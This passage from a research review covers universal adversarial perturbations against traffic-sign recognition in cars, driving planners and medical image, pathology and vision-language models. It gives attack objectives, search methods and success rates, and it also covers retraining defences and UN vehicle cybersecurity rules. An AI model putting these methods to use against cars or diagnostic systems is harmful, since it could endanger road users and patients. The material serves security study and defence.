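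This makes a sign harder to hide, because one successful detection can undo the attack. It makes a false sign easier to create, because the car needs to detect it only once. Suppose a car has m independent chances to detect and store a sign. If an attack hides a real sign with probability p each time, and another makes a false sign appear with probability q each time, then

P(real sign stays hidden) = pᵐ

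P(false sign registers) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If a detector has 20 independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has about a 12% probability (0.9²⁰) of hiding it every time. A false sign that appears only 10% of the time has about an 88% probability (1 − 0.9²⁰) of being detected at least once.

The number of chances depends on the car:

m = D / (v t)

Here D is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to store a detection. At 30 mph, a range of 30 metres gives about 20 chances if t is 0.11 seconds. But the experiments show only that t is no more than one second. If t were a full second, the car would have about two chances, and the same attack would hide the sign about 80% of the time. Misses also tend to come in runs, which helps an attacker who wants to hide a sign.

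A car at 5 mph has six times as many chances to detect the sign as one at 30 mph. In the example, the probability of hiding the sign would fall from 0.12 at 30 mph to about three in a million at 5 mph. The car park test may therefore have underestimated how well hiding attacks would work at normal road speeds.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to printed stop signs, using speeds of 25 to 35 mph and t from 0.05 to 1 second. The table gives white-box results for hiding attacks.

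| Attack | Average success per frame | Success allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Zhao and colleagues had also designed a false stop sign. It worked in about a third as many frames as their hiding attack, but its estimated success rate with memory was 87.6%. On models not used to compute the attacks, the estimates were 64.2% for the false sign and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

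But memory probably isn't the main reason so many attacks failed in the car park. All six attacks failed on the one car that didn't keep a sign for even 20 seconds, while the car on which two attacks succeeded kept signs for longer. The attacks may have transferred badly to most of the cars' models.

### False signs on newer cars

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs on two production cars. Their patterns are meant to look like logos or street art to people but like traffic signs to a detector. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a false stop sign was real, compared with 90% for an actual stop sign.

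Each pattern works across distances, angles and lighting conditions, and to a large extent across models. A false stop sign computed on YOLOv5 worked in 82.7% of digital tests, averaged over eight detectors. Ma and colleagues tested a false 5 km/h speed limit and a false "children crossing" sign on the production cars, with ten runs for each scenario. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. Between runs, the team moved the car away and cleared its memory so that one success could not carry over to the next.

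This fits the prediction that creating false signs is easier than hiding real ones, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different cars and methods of attack. Ma and colleagues also checked only what the car displayed. They tested braking in a simulator, where their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs and earlier patterns never did. The simulated car recognised the earlier patterns only at short range, too late to affect its decision. Even a car with memory must detect a false sign early enough to act on it.

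### End-to-end planners and robot cars

Some newer systems use one network to plan a path directly from camera images, with no separate detector or tracker. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested such planners on recorded driving scenes, using patches that are universal across camera frames. With the planner DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. Another planner, GTRS-Dense, was much less sensitive to patches overall, although its collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% in one recorded drive. Digital perturbations degraded it substantially, so its resistance to patches may not extend to stronger attacks.

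Besides fixed patterns, attacks on such systems can use changing patterns or readable text. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a lead vehicle steers the car behind it by changing the patch it displays as the two cars drive. The text attack described in The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* changed a driving model's decision in 81.8% of tests.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, attacked small robot cars that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. They assumed that the attacker had already broken into the car's software. The robot computed new image-specific adversarial perturbations as it drove. The stronger method shifted the steering command by 0.42 on average. It also increased processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, a slowdown that a precomputed universal perturbation would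 mostly avoid.

Part of that steering error may come from random noise rather than the optimisation. The attack began with random changes of up to 1 unit per pixel value, and its ten optimisation steps of 0.01 could then shift each value by at most 0.1.

An attacker with this much access could more simply alter the steering command directly. When Nguyen and colleagues did this, the command shifted by 0.72 with almost no extra processing. Projecting false lane lines onto the track shifted it by 0.27 and required no access to the software. For attacks on vehicles, physical patterns therefore seem a more realistic use of adversarial methods than faint digital noise.

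### What UN rules ask of manufacturers

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets cybersecurity requirements for vehicle approval in countries that apply it. A manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system that covers each vehicle type from development until the last vehicle of that type is off the road. An approval authority certifies the system for up to three years at a time.

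For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test those protections before approval. The approval authority also tests a vehicle, focusing on the highest risks. After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks and new vulnerabilities, respond within a reasonable time to those that need fixing, and report at least once a year.

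The regulation's list of threats does not mention adversarial patches or perturbations. The closest entry covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet that interferes with a gearbox sensor. Its countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not stop someone from putting a sticker on a stop sign. A more useful entry suggests countering manipulated sensor data by comparing data from different sources.

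Manufacturers must also consider relevant risks that are not on the list, and the published attacks on production cars give them good reason to include false and hidden signs. But UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", so a manufacturer could argue that the rules don't cover a printed pattern, which leaves the car's electronics untouched. The regulation sets no minimum success rate for recognising altered signs, so a manufacturer that does consider them must still decide, with the approval authority, how much testing is enough.

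Newer, broader rules for driverless vehicles require a safety case, a documented argument that the automated driving system is safe enough. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case could cover a sign misread because of a sticker, whether or not the authorities regard the sticker as a cyberattack.

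## How can one perturbation corrupt a medical image classifier?

A medical image classifier gives each scan a single label, so an attacker only has to change that label, without suppressing extra boxes or defeating a tracker as in an attack on object detection. Adding one faint pattern to the image file before the network processes it is often enough. The same pattern works across images of one kind, such as chest X-rays, but tends to work badly on networks it was not computed for.

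Much of the evidence comes from Kazuhiro Takemoto's group at the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists nearly 60 studies of attacks on medical imaging. Five use universal perturbations, and three of those are from Takemoto's group. These three studies appeared in 2021 and 2022 and attacked convolutional networks that were already several years old, so their exact figures may not hold for current systems.

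### Three kinds of image, seven networks

Hirano and colleagues used chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. They took seven networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained them further on the medical images, a procedure called transfer learning or fine-tuning. On average, the resulting classifiers correctly classified 87.3% of the skin photographs, 95.8% of the retinal scans and 98.4% of the X-rays.

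To compute a perturbation, they went through the training images one at a time, as in the 2016 algorithm. They calculated each image's update to the perturbation with the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy instead of DeepFool, because it takes less computation and can also target a chosen label.

The ℓ₂ limit is 6% of the average image norm for retinal scans and 4% for skin photographs and X-rays, but the retinal limit is not larger in absolute terms. Retinal scans are much darker than X-rays, so their limit is about 900, compared with about 1,600 for X-rays.

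The table gives fooling rates on test images, with the rate for random noise of the same size in brackets.

| Network | Skin photographs | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 92.2% (14.1%) | 70.2% (1.0%) | 81.7% (2.4%) |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 94.5% (16.7%) | 69.6% (1.4%) | 78.0% (2.6%) |
| ResNet50 | 91.9% (11.6%) | 71.2% (1.1%) | 72.6% (7.2%) |
| DenseNet 121 | 93.8% (12.0%) | 68.8% (1.3%) | 69.8% (3.9%) |
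| DenseNet 169 | 93.8% (11.7%) | 50.3% (1.3%) | 67.6% (2.8%) |
| VGG16 | 87.6% (4.9%) | 72.4% (0.2%) | 49.8% (2.2%) |
| VGG19 | 89.2% (5.2%) | 72.8% (0.4%) | 49.3% (3.9%) |

These are white-box results. Perturbations computed on Inception V3 fooled the other networks on about 45% of skin photographs, 10% of X-rays and 2% of retinal scans, and the retinal rate is hardly better than that of random noise. In the 2016 ImageNet experiments, every perturbation fooled every other network on at least 39% of images. Hirano and colleagues suggest that transfer may need colour images and many classes. The higher rate on skin photographs would fit that explanation, but they did not test it separately.

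### When half the labels change

A fooling rate near 50% on the X-rays looks like a partial failure of the attack. But half of the test X-rays showed pneumonia and half did not. If a pattern makes the network label every X-ray "pneumonia", the label changes only on the normal half, and the fooling rate is 50%. In general, when all images collapse into one label, the fooling rate is

1 − (share of images that had this label before the attack)

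For K equally common classes, that is 1 − 1/K, or 50% for two classes and 75% for four.

With the perturbation added, VGG16 labelled most X-rays "pneumonia" and VGG19 labelled most "normal". Their fooling rates differ by half a percentage point, although VGG16 raised false alarms and VGG19 missed disease. Hirano and colleagues describe the VGG networks as relatively robust. That seems wrong for the X-rays, because a network that gives nearly every patient the same answer can't be used for diagnosis.

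The retinal scans came in four equally common classes, so a model that gave every scan the same label would produce a rate of 75%. Most of the rates in that column are close to this. Inception V3 labelled most scans as choroidal neovascularisation, a growth of abnormal blood vessels beneath the retina. ResNet50 most often labelled them as diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina.

Ordinary moles made up 2,016 of the 3,015 skin photographs in the test set, so pushing every image into that class could change only about a third of the labels. Pushing every image into dermatofibroma, a harmless lump with just 39 test images, could change almost all of them. An algorithm designed to change as many labels as possible should therefore push images toward rare diagnoses. On Inception V3, it did push most images to dermatofibroma or to actinic keratosis, a class of early skin changes with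 98 test images. On VGG16, the most common diagnosis after the attack was benign keratosis, which covers 11% of the test images. Pushing every image into that class could change at most about 89% of the labels, and the measured rate was 87.6%.

On X-rays, the perturbation made Inception V3 label most pneumonia cases "normal" and most normal cases "pneumonia". A collapse onto one label can't explain the 81.7% result, since it would produce no more than about 50%. A fixed pattern can't cause both kinds of error in a linear classifier, so the swap fits the account in which decision boundaries curve around the images.

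This limit doesn't apply to an attacker interested in only one class. *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), a paper on tissue slides, describes a perturbation computed only from images whose correct label is positive. It reports that the perturbation worked on 319 of 376 unseen positive images (84.8%) that the network had classified correctly. The attack is universal only within the positive class.

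### Choosing the diagnosis

Hirano and colleagues also computed targeted perturbations, limiting their size to only 2% for skin photographs and X-rays and again to 6% for retinal scans. With one pattern, Inception V3 labelled 94% of skin photographs as melanoma, compared with 12% with random noise. Another made it label 93% of X-rays as pneumonia (47% with noise), and a third made it label 96% as normal (53% with noise). On the retinal scans, the success rate was 96% when the target label was abnormal blood vessels and 84% when it was a healthy retina, compared with about 25% with noise for both.

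Some targeted attacks succeeded less often. VGG16 labelled only 40% of skin photographs as melanoma, and the "healthy retina" pattern worked on only 32 to 42% of scans with the two VGG and two DenseNet networks. None of the targeted patterns computed on Inception V3 worked appreciably better than noise on another network.

### Retraining the classifier

Adversarial retraining adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. Hirano and colleagues tried it on Inception V3. They computed ten perturbations, added a randomly chosen one to each image in half of the training set, and trained the network for five more epochs (passes through the data). They then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network and measured its effect. They ran this cycle five times. The network's accuracy on clean images did not fall.

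| Images | Fooling rate before | Fooling rate after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 92.2% | 82.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Retinal scans | 70.2% | 13.1% |

The improvement on X-rays is mostly misleading, because after the fifth round the perturbation made the network label most X-rays "normal" instead of swapping its answers. On the skin photographs, the dominant diagnosis changed from actinic keratosis after the third round to benign keratosis after the fourth and melanoma after the fifth. Much the same seems to have happened in the 2016 retraining experiment.

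Only the retinal classifier clearly benefited, and it still labelled about 40% of healthy retinas as diabetic macular oedema. Healthy retinas are a quarter of the images, so this mistake accounts for about 10 of the remaining 13 percentage points.

Retraining worked much better against targeted perturbations. For retinal scans and X-rays, their success rate fell from about 95% to the level expected without an attack. When the target label was melanoma, it fell to about 30%, compared with the 10% of images that would have received that label without an attack. A likely reason is that a targeted attack has to produce one particular label, so it can't use a different one when retraining makes that label harder to reach.

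### Using only the classifier's scores

The attacks described so far need the network's gradients and its training images. *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (Koga and Takemoto, 2021) describes an attack that needs neither. The attacker needs some scans of the type the classifier diagnoses and must be able to see the classifier's confidence in every possible diagnosis.

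Their method is hill climbing, a search that tries small random changes and keeps those that help. It starts with an empty perturbation δ. In each round, it picks a random smooth wave pattern, adds a little of it to δ or subtracts it, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the norm limit. It keeps the new version δ′ if the network becomes less confident in its original labels, summed over all the images in the attacker's set X:

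Σ p(C(x) | x + δ′) < Σ p(C(x) | x + δ), for x in X

Here C(x) is the label the network gives the clean image and p is its confidence in that label. For a targeted attack, the search instead keeps changes that raise the total confidence in the chosen diagnosis.

The method usually succeeded on 40 to 90% of images, excluding the cases in which it did no better than noise. On skin photographs, the untargeted perturbations fooled three networks on 72 to 79% of images, compared with 92% for the white-box attack on Inception V3. On X-rays, the rate was 42 to 52%, because the networks labelled most images "pneumonia". The search never found the pattern that makes Inception V3 swap the two labels. With an ℓ₂ limit, the method fooled ResNet50 on only 5.5% of retinal scans, but the rate was 69.3% when the limit applied to each pixel separately.

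A universal perturbation computed from 100 skin photographs was enough to fool Inception V3 or VGG16 on more than half of unseen images. For ResNet50, the fooling rate was about 30% with 100 photographs and over 60% with 500.

The number of queries is a bigger obstacle than the number of images. In the main experiment on skin photographs, the search could run for 5,000 rounds and test one or two changes per round on 1,000 images, for a total of up to 10 million queries. Koga and Takemoto think this matters little because the attacker needs to run the search only once. That is true of the computation, but a hospital system that limits or logs queries could stop the search long before it finished. A system that returns only a diagnosis, without confidence scores, would block this version of the attack altogether.

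### Using ordinary photographs

Hospitals restrict access to patients' scans, so an attacker may find it hard to collect even a few hundred. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto tested whether ordinary photographs would work instead. For each medical network, they used 100,000 photographs from a public collection, either ImageNet or Open Images, to compute a perturbation that changed the network's diagnoses of those photographs. For the retinal and X-ray networks, they first converted the photographs to greyscale.

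Medical data are scarce, so developers build medical image classifiers by fine-tuning networks already trained on photographs. Fine-tuning changes large networks surprisingly little, so a pattern that disrupts a network's response to photographs may also disrupt its response to scans. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites a finding that classifiers pre-trained on photographs are less robust to attack when applied to medical images.

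At the 4% limit, the perturbations from photographs fooled Inception V3 on about 80% of skin photographs and 50% of X-rays. On retinal scans, at an 8% limit, the rate was 40 to 60%, depending on the photograph collection.

The 50% on X-rays again reflects a collapse into one label, this time "normal". The X-ray networks labelled about 80% of the ordinary photographs as pneumonia, so an algorithm designed to change as many of those labels as possible will produce a perturbation that pushes images towards "normal". The perturbation pushes real X-rays the same way.

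The table compares targeted success rates on Inception V3. The limit on every perturbation is 4% for skin photographs and X-rays and 8% for retinal scans. The "scores only" column comes from Koga and Takemoto, and the others come from Minagi and colleagues.

| Target diagnosis | Random noise | Gradients and medical images | Gradients and ImageNet photographs | Scores only, medical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
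| Melanoma | 14.5% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 60.9% |
| Ordinary mole | 64.1% | 97.9% | 98.8% | 63.8% |
| Abnormal retinal blood vessels | 26.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 92.2% |
| Healthy retina | 27.6% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 27.3% |
| Pneumonia | 45.0% | 97.8% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| No pneumonia | 55.7% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 67.1% |

An attacker with access to the gradients lost almost no effectiveness by using photographs, except when the target was pneumonia, the label the classifier already gave most photographs. Other networks had different exceptions. On VGG16, for example, the melanoma pattern made from photographs did barely better than noise (10.5%).

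Without the gradients, the attacker could produce false alarms far more easily than false reassurance. On Inception V3, the score-based attack did no better than noise at making skin images look like ordinary moles or retinal images look healthy. It also failed to make retinal images look healthy on the other two networks, but it made VGG16 classify 97.4% of X-rays as normal. Koga and Takemoto think the attack could add little on skin images because moles were already the most common class. This can't explain the failure on retinal images, because all four retinal classes were equally common.

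If transfer learning causes the weakness, training a medical network from scratch should remove it. Minagi and colleagues trained Inception V3 this way and attacked it with perturbations twice as large as before.

| Images | Fooling rate, from medical images | Fooling rate, from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 92.7% | 50.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 45.9% | 22.2% |
| Retinal scans | 74.5% | 75.3% |

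Photographs became much less useful for attacking the skin and X-ray networks. On retinal scans they worked as well as medical images, and the rate of 75% again suggests a complete collapse, so transfer learning can't fully explain the vulnerability there. Training from scratch also reduced accuracy on skin photographs from 87.7% to 79.2%, although accuracy barely changed for the other two kinds of image.

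The score-based attack still needs scans, and the photograph-based attack still needs the network's parameters. Minagi and colleagues point out that developers often publish medical networks or share them between hospitals, and that an attacker might estimate a private network's parameters from the public network it was built on. They also suggest running a score-based search on ordinary photographs, which would need neither scans nor parameters, but they did not try it.

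### Radiology since 2022

Recent work on radiology classifiers seems to take universal perturbations for granted and focus on other attacks, including two that don't use one fixed pattern. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cites universal perturbations as evidence that one pattern can generalise across X-rays, but examines whether a classifier can fail on an altered image that still looks like a plausible X-ray. In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) change clinical concepts to produce X-rays and reports that resemble realistic misdiagnoses. Models that resisted conventional attacks did significantly worse against these images.

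Older, image-specific attacks still work. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), two standard gradient attacks changed the predicted class of 93 to 100% of images, including chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs.

New universal attacks have mainly targeted larger, more general models. For example, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* reports one pattern that cut accuracy on unseen images to about 12%.

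### Segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so that a doctor can see or measure the outline of a tumour or a heart chamber. The usual accuracy measure is the Dice score, which compares the predicted region A with the correct region B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If a tumour covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels, but only 50 of them are correct, the score is 0.5. An attack can lower the score by shifting the outline or making the region disappear.

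Universal perturbations for segmentation date back to 2017, when Metzen et al., in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, found barely perceptible patterns that made a network return nearly the same segmentation for any input. Another kind of pattern removed one class, such as all pedestrians, and left the rest of the output mostly unchanged. The medical counterpart would remove tumours from the segmentation of every scan but keep the normal outlines of the surrounding organs, which might make the output look more trustworthy than an obviously broken one.

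There is little evidence that a single perturbation can corrupt medical image segmentation. Only one of the segmentation attacks that Dong and colleagues list is universal, a 2020 white-box attack on MRI scans. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, Budathoki and Dhakal (2025) fine-tuned CLIPSeg, a network that segments whatever a text prompt names, on medical images and then attacked it. They report looking for a universal perturbation but not finding one.

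That failure is weak evidence about how robust the network is. The paper gives no details of the search and elsewhere lists universal perturbations as future work. Its image-specific attacks also look poorly tuned. On heart ultrasound, the smallest version of PGD, the repeated gradient method, cut the Dice score from 89.9% to 46.6%. But on images of bowel polyps, tripling the perturbation limit made PGD weaker, with the score rising from 71.3% to 79.2%. A larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a good search should never do worse with it. On skin photographs, PGD was weaker than the one-step method at every limit.

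Black-box attacks on medical segmentation are possible for single images. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* describes successful attacks limited to 500 queries, far fewer than the millions that Koga and Takemoto's search could need to find a universal pattern.

Research on universal attacks has moved faster for general-purpose segmentation, especially for the Segment Anything Model (SAM) and its successors. These models outline whatever a user points to, so an attack must work for many prompts as well as many images. *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) found that universal perturbations with a maximum pixel change of 8 worked on unseen images, and that a change of 4 still noticeably degraded SAM's outlines. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) extended the attack to video with SAM2. During optimisation, the attack divides each frame into regions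 and gives each a random prompt, so that the perturbation does not depend on where the user clicks. It also disrupts consistency between neighbouring frames.

SAM3 also accepts text prompts, and Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack it under point, box and text prompts in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) targets the step in which SAM3 predicts whether the requested concept is present. This resembles hiding objects from a detector by lowering their objectness scores, because in both cases the later steps depend on one early prediction.

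These attacks matter for medicine because, as *Robust SAM* (2025) notes, researchers have adapted SAM to medical segmentation. An attacker could compute a pattern on the public model and hope it still works on a copy that a hospital's supplier has fine-tuned. This is harder than the attack by Minagi and colleagues, who had the gradients of the finished medical network. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) found that earlier universal methods transfer only to a limited extent from SAM to models built on it. If that also holds for medical versions, fine-tuning offers some protection against patterns made on the public model, but none against an attacker who obtains the fine-tuned one.

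## Are medical foundation models and vision-language models vulnerable too?

The classifiers that Hirano and colleagues attacked in 2021 each had a single task, such as detecting pneumonia. Many newer medical tools share a foundation model, a large network that one developer trains on a huge collection of images and others adapt to their own tasks. One universal perturbation can badly degrade the performance of several of these models at once. Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, are vulnerable too, but most of the evidence comes from image-specific attacks.

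### One network behind many tools

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. A scanned slide can have billions of pixels, so software cuts it into small square tiles. Papers call these tiles "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches. A pathology foundation model turns each tile into an embedding.

Such models learn from millions of slides without a pathologist labelling each one, as *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* explains. A developer can then train a small classifier on their embeddings with few labelled examples. Tools use these embeddings to predict things such as diagnosis, molecular changes and patient outcomes, according to Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, says the models are starting to support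 cancer detection in clinical work.

If f is the foundation model, tool number k computes gₖ(f(x)). An attacker who changes f(x) changes the input to every tool, without needing to know what any of them does. The damage can still differ between tools. If tool k is linear with weights wₖ, its score changes by

wₖ · (f(x + v) − f(x))

This is large if the embedding moves along wₖ and zero if it moves at right angles to it.

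*The Butterfly Effect in Pathology* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an image-specific attack on three models that combine the tile embeddings into one embedding for the whole slide. The attack changed one random tile per slide, about 0.1% of the tiles, and altered its pixel values by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. It moved the slide's embedding as far from the original as it could. The attack had full access to the foundation model but none to the diagnostic tools. The table gives each tool's accuracy before and after the one-step version of the attack.

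| Task | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in a lymph node | 84.3% → 51.3% | 95.3% → 45.4% | 98.3% → 41.8% |
| Brain tumour subtype | 90.6% → 86.0% | 89.9% → 28.3% | 95.9% → 66.6% |
| IDH gene mutation | 91.1% → 89.6% | 88.6% → 51.5% | 92.0% → 84.5% |
| Oestrogen receptor status | 87.6% → 87.5% | 83.3% → 57.1% | 85.6% → 80.2% |

The attack seriously impaired every tool that used PRISM. With TITAN, it ruined tumour detection but lowered accuracy on gene mutations by only 7.5 percentage points. Tumour detection may be especially vulnerable because one tile that looks cancerous can make a whole slide positive, which fits the finding that healthy slides were easier to attack. Liu and colleagues write that the worst loss of accuracy was 20%, but their table includes losses of more than 50 percentage points.

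Foundation models also have weaknesses that don't depend on an attacker. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) found that all 20 models it tested lacked robustness to differences in laboratory procedures and scanners.

### UTAP, a universal attack on embeddings

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed one pattern to add to every tile. They call it a universal and transferable adversarial perturbation, or UTAP. The pattern p starts at zero, and each step adjusts it to lower the average cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings of a few tiles:

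cos(f(x), f(x + p)) = f(x) · f(x + p) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x + p)‖)

A value of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The formula doesn't include a diagnosis, so the attacker doesn't need labels or have to choose a particular tool to attack. After each step, the algorithm clips every pixel change to at most 20.

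Two additions help the pattern transfer to other models:

- **Random masking** adds only about half of the pattern at each step. It divides the pattern into 256 small blocks and picks 130 of them at random, so the attack can't rely on any one area.
- **Attention dropping** ignores the part of the gradient that passes through the network's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates different blocks of an image. The pattern then has to disrupt how the network represents each block. Wang and colleagues argue that attention patterns differ more between models.

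The computation took about 13 minutes on one graphics card, with 900 tiles. Using 100,000 tiles brought no significant improvement.

The main test used colorectal tissue tiles in nine classes, from 50 patients whose tissue was not used to compute the pattern. For each of seven foundation models, the team trained a linear classifier on clean embeddings and left it unchanged during the attack. They computed the pattern on UNI2-h alone, so the results for the other models are black-box.

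| Foundation model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with UTAP |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (white-box) | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% |

Accuracy also dropped substantially on the other four models. Random guessing among nine classes is right about 11% of the time, so the attack had made UNI2-h's embeddings almost useless to its classifier. Random noise with the same pixel limit had almost no effect. In plots of the embeddings, the clean tiles formed a separate cluster for each kind of tissue, while the attacked tiles were bunched together. Unlike the 2016 perturbations, UTAP did not push most images towards one dominant label.

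The same pattern also worked on other kinds of tissue. The 2025 paper reports that accuracy fell by about 20% on six tumour types from an unseen collection. The published version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, gives a range of 16.1% to 51.6%, depending on the model. It also adds two convolutional networks to the original seven models, which are all transformers. On a collection of lung and colon images, the pattern cut one network's accuracy from 92.8% to 46.9% and the other's from 83.1% to 20.0%. Ye and colleagues' transformer perturbation also transferred to convolutional networks.

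The team attributes this transfer to faint grid lines in the pattern, which match the blocks into which the transformers divide an image, and to dark spots that resemble cell nuclei. Pathology models have to respond to nuclei because their shape and density matter for diagnosis. If the false nuclei cause the errors, UTAP supports the view that universal perturbations act as features. The grid lines can't explain the effect on convolutional networks, which don't divide images this way.

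### Strength, transfer and visibility

A pattern that fits one model very closely tends to work less well on others. When Wang and colleagues removed masking and attention dropping, the attack became stronger on UNI2-h and weaker on the other models. Increasing the optimisation step size eventually had a similar effect. The step size is set so that the steps over the whole run add up to θ times the pixel limit. Raising θ kept strengthening the attack on UNI2-h, but transfer to other models was best at θ = 10 and then declined.

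An attacker can also compute the pattern on several models, switching between them every eight steps. Using more models made the attack affect other models more evenly, but it did less damage to each model used to compute the pattern.

Raising the pixel limit steadily lowered accuracy on all seven models but also made the pattern easier to see. Wang and colleagues describe attacked tiles at a limit of 20 as almost indistinguishable from the originals and show them side by side. That limit is twice the one in the 2016 experiments and five times Liu and colleagues' limit, so calling the pattern "faint" understates its strength.

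They also compared UTAP with narrower attacks on UNI2-h. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Tiles used to compute it | New tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Image-specific, one pattern per tile | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Class-specific, one pattern per tissue type | 1.4% | 29.8% |
| Universal (UTAP) | 14.1% | 12.3% |

As expected, an image-specific pattern is useless on other tiles. More surprisingly, the universal pattern beat the class-specific ones on new tiles, even though each of those had to work on only one type of tissue. The objective may explain this, because the narrower attacks were designed to make the classifier wrong rather than to disrupt the embedding. In a separate test, a universal pattern designed to make the classifier wrong transferred less well than UTAP.

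### From tiles to whole slides

Because doctors need an answer for a patient rather than for one tile, the published UTAP paper tests SlideChat, a vision-language model that answers questions about whole slides. The team computed a universal pattern on CONCH, the network that supplies SlideChat's tile embeddings, and added it to all the tiles. SlideChat's accuracy on oestrogen receptor status, which helps doctors choose a breast cancer treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Its accuracy across all tasks fell less, from 54.2% to 49.1%.

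The paper concludes that errors in the tiles accumulate in the slide-level answer, but its results don't support this well. SlideChat's overall accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points, even though the attacker had full access to the image encoder and altered every tile. However, SlideChat was right only about half the time before the attack, so it had less accuracy to lose than the tile classifiers.

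CONCH can also classify tiles by comparing them with written descriptions. The pattern computed on UNI2-h, without access to CONCH, reduced CONCH's accuracy on this task from 79.1% to 69.8%. Perturbing an image can therefore weaken the model's ability to match it with text.

### Hiding the attack in the background

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked six vision-language models with MedFocusLeak, an image-specific method that leaves the diagnostically important part of the image alone. For each image, a language model slightly alters the correct findings, such as by changing "mild" to "moderate", and the researchers turn the false findings into a target image. A segmentation model then locates the diagnostically important part, and the attack selects ten square areas outside it.

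The attack changes pixels in those areas by at most 16. It pulls the embeddings of random crops towards those of the target, using four surrogate models, and draws the surrogates' attention to the background:

minimise −E[cos(e(τ(x + M⊙δ)), e(τ(x*)))] + λ (log A_fg − log A_bg)

Here e is a surrogate's embedding, τ is a random crop, x* is the target image and M restricts the perturbation δ to the background. A_fg and A_bg are the total attention on the diagnostic region and on the altered background. The optimisation does not use the six victim models, so the results are black-box.

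GPT-4 rated each attack from 0 to 1 by comparing the victim model's answers for the clean and attacked images. It gave high ratings when the answer to the attacked image changed an important diagnostic detail but still described the same kind of scan. The table shows average ratings for three of the victim models. A medical image model computed the image similarity, where 1 means identical.

| Attack | Scope | InternVL | QwenVL | BioMedLlama-Vision | Image similarity |
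|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-Bard | Image-specific | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| AnyAttack | One pattern per target output | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| AttackVLM | Image-specific | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| M-Attack | Image-specific | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| FOA-Attack | Image-specific | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| MedFocusLeak | Image-specific | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

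Ghosh and colleagues describe both AnyAttack and M-Attack as universal, but M-Attack optimises a new perturbation for each image. An AnyAttack pattern can be added to any image to produce one chosen output. However, each medical image had its own false findings, so AnyAttack probably also needed a new pattern for each one. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about how well a single fixed pattern would work.

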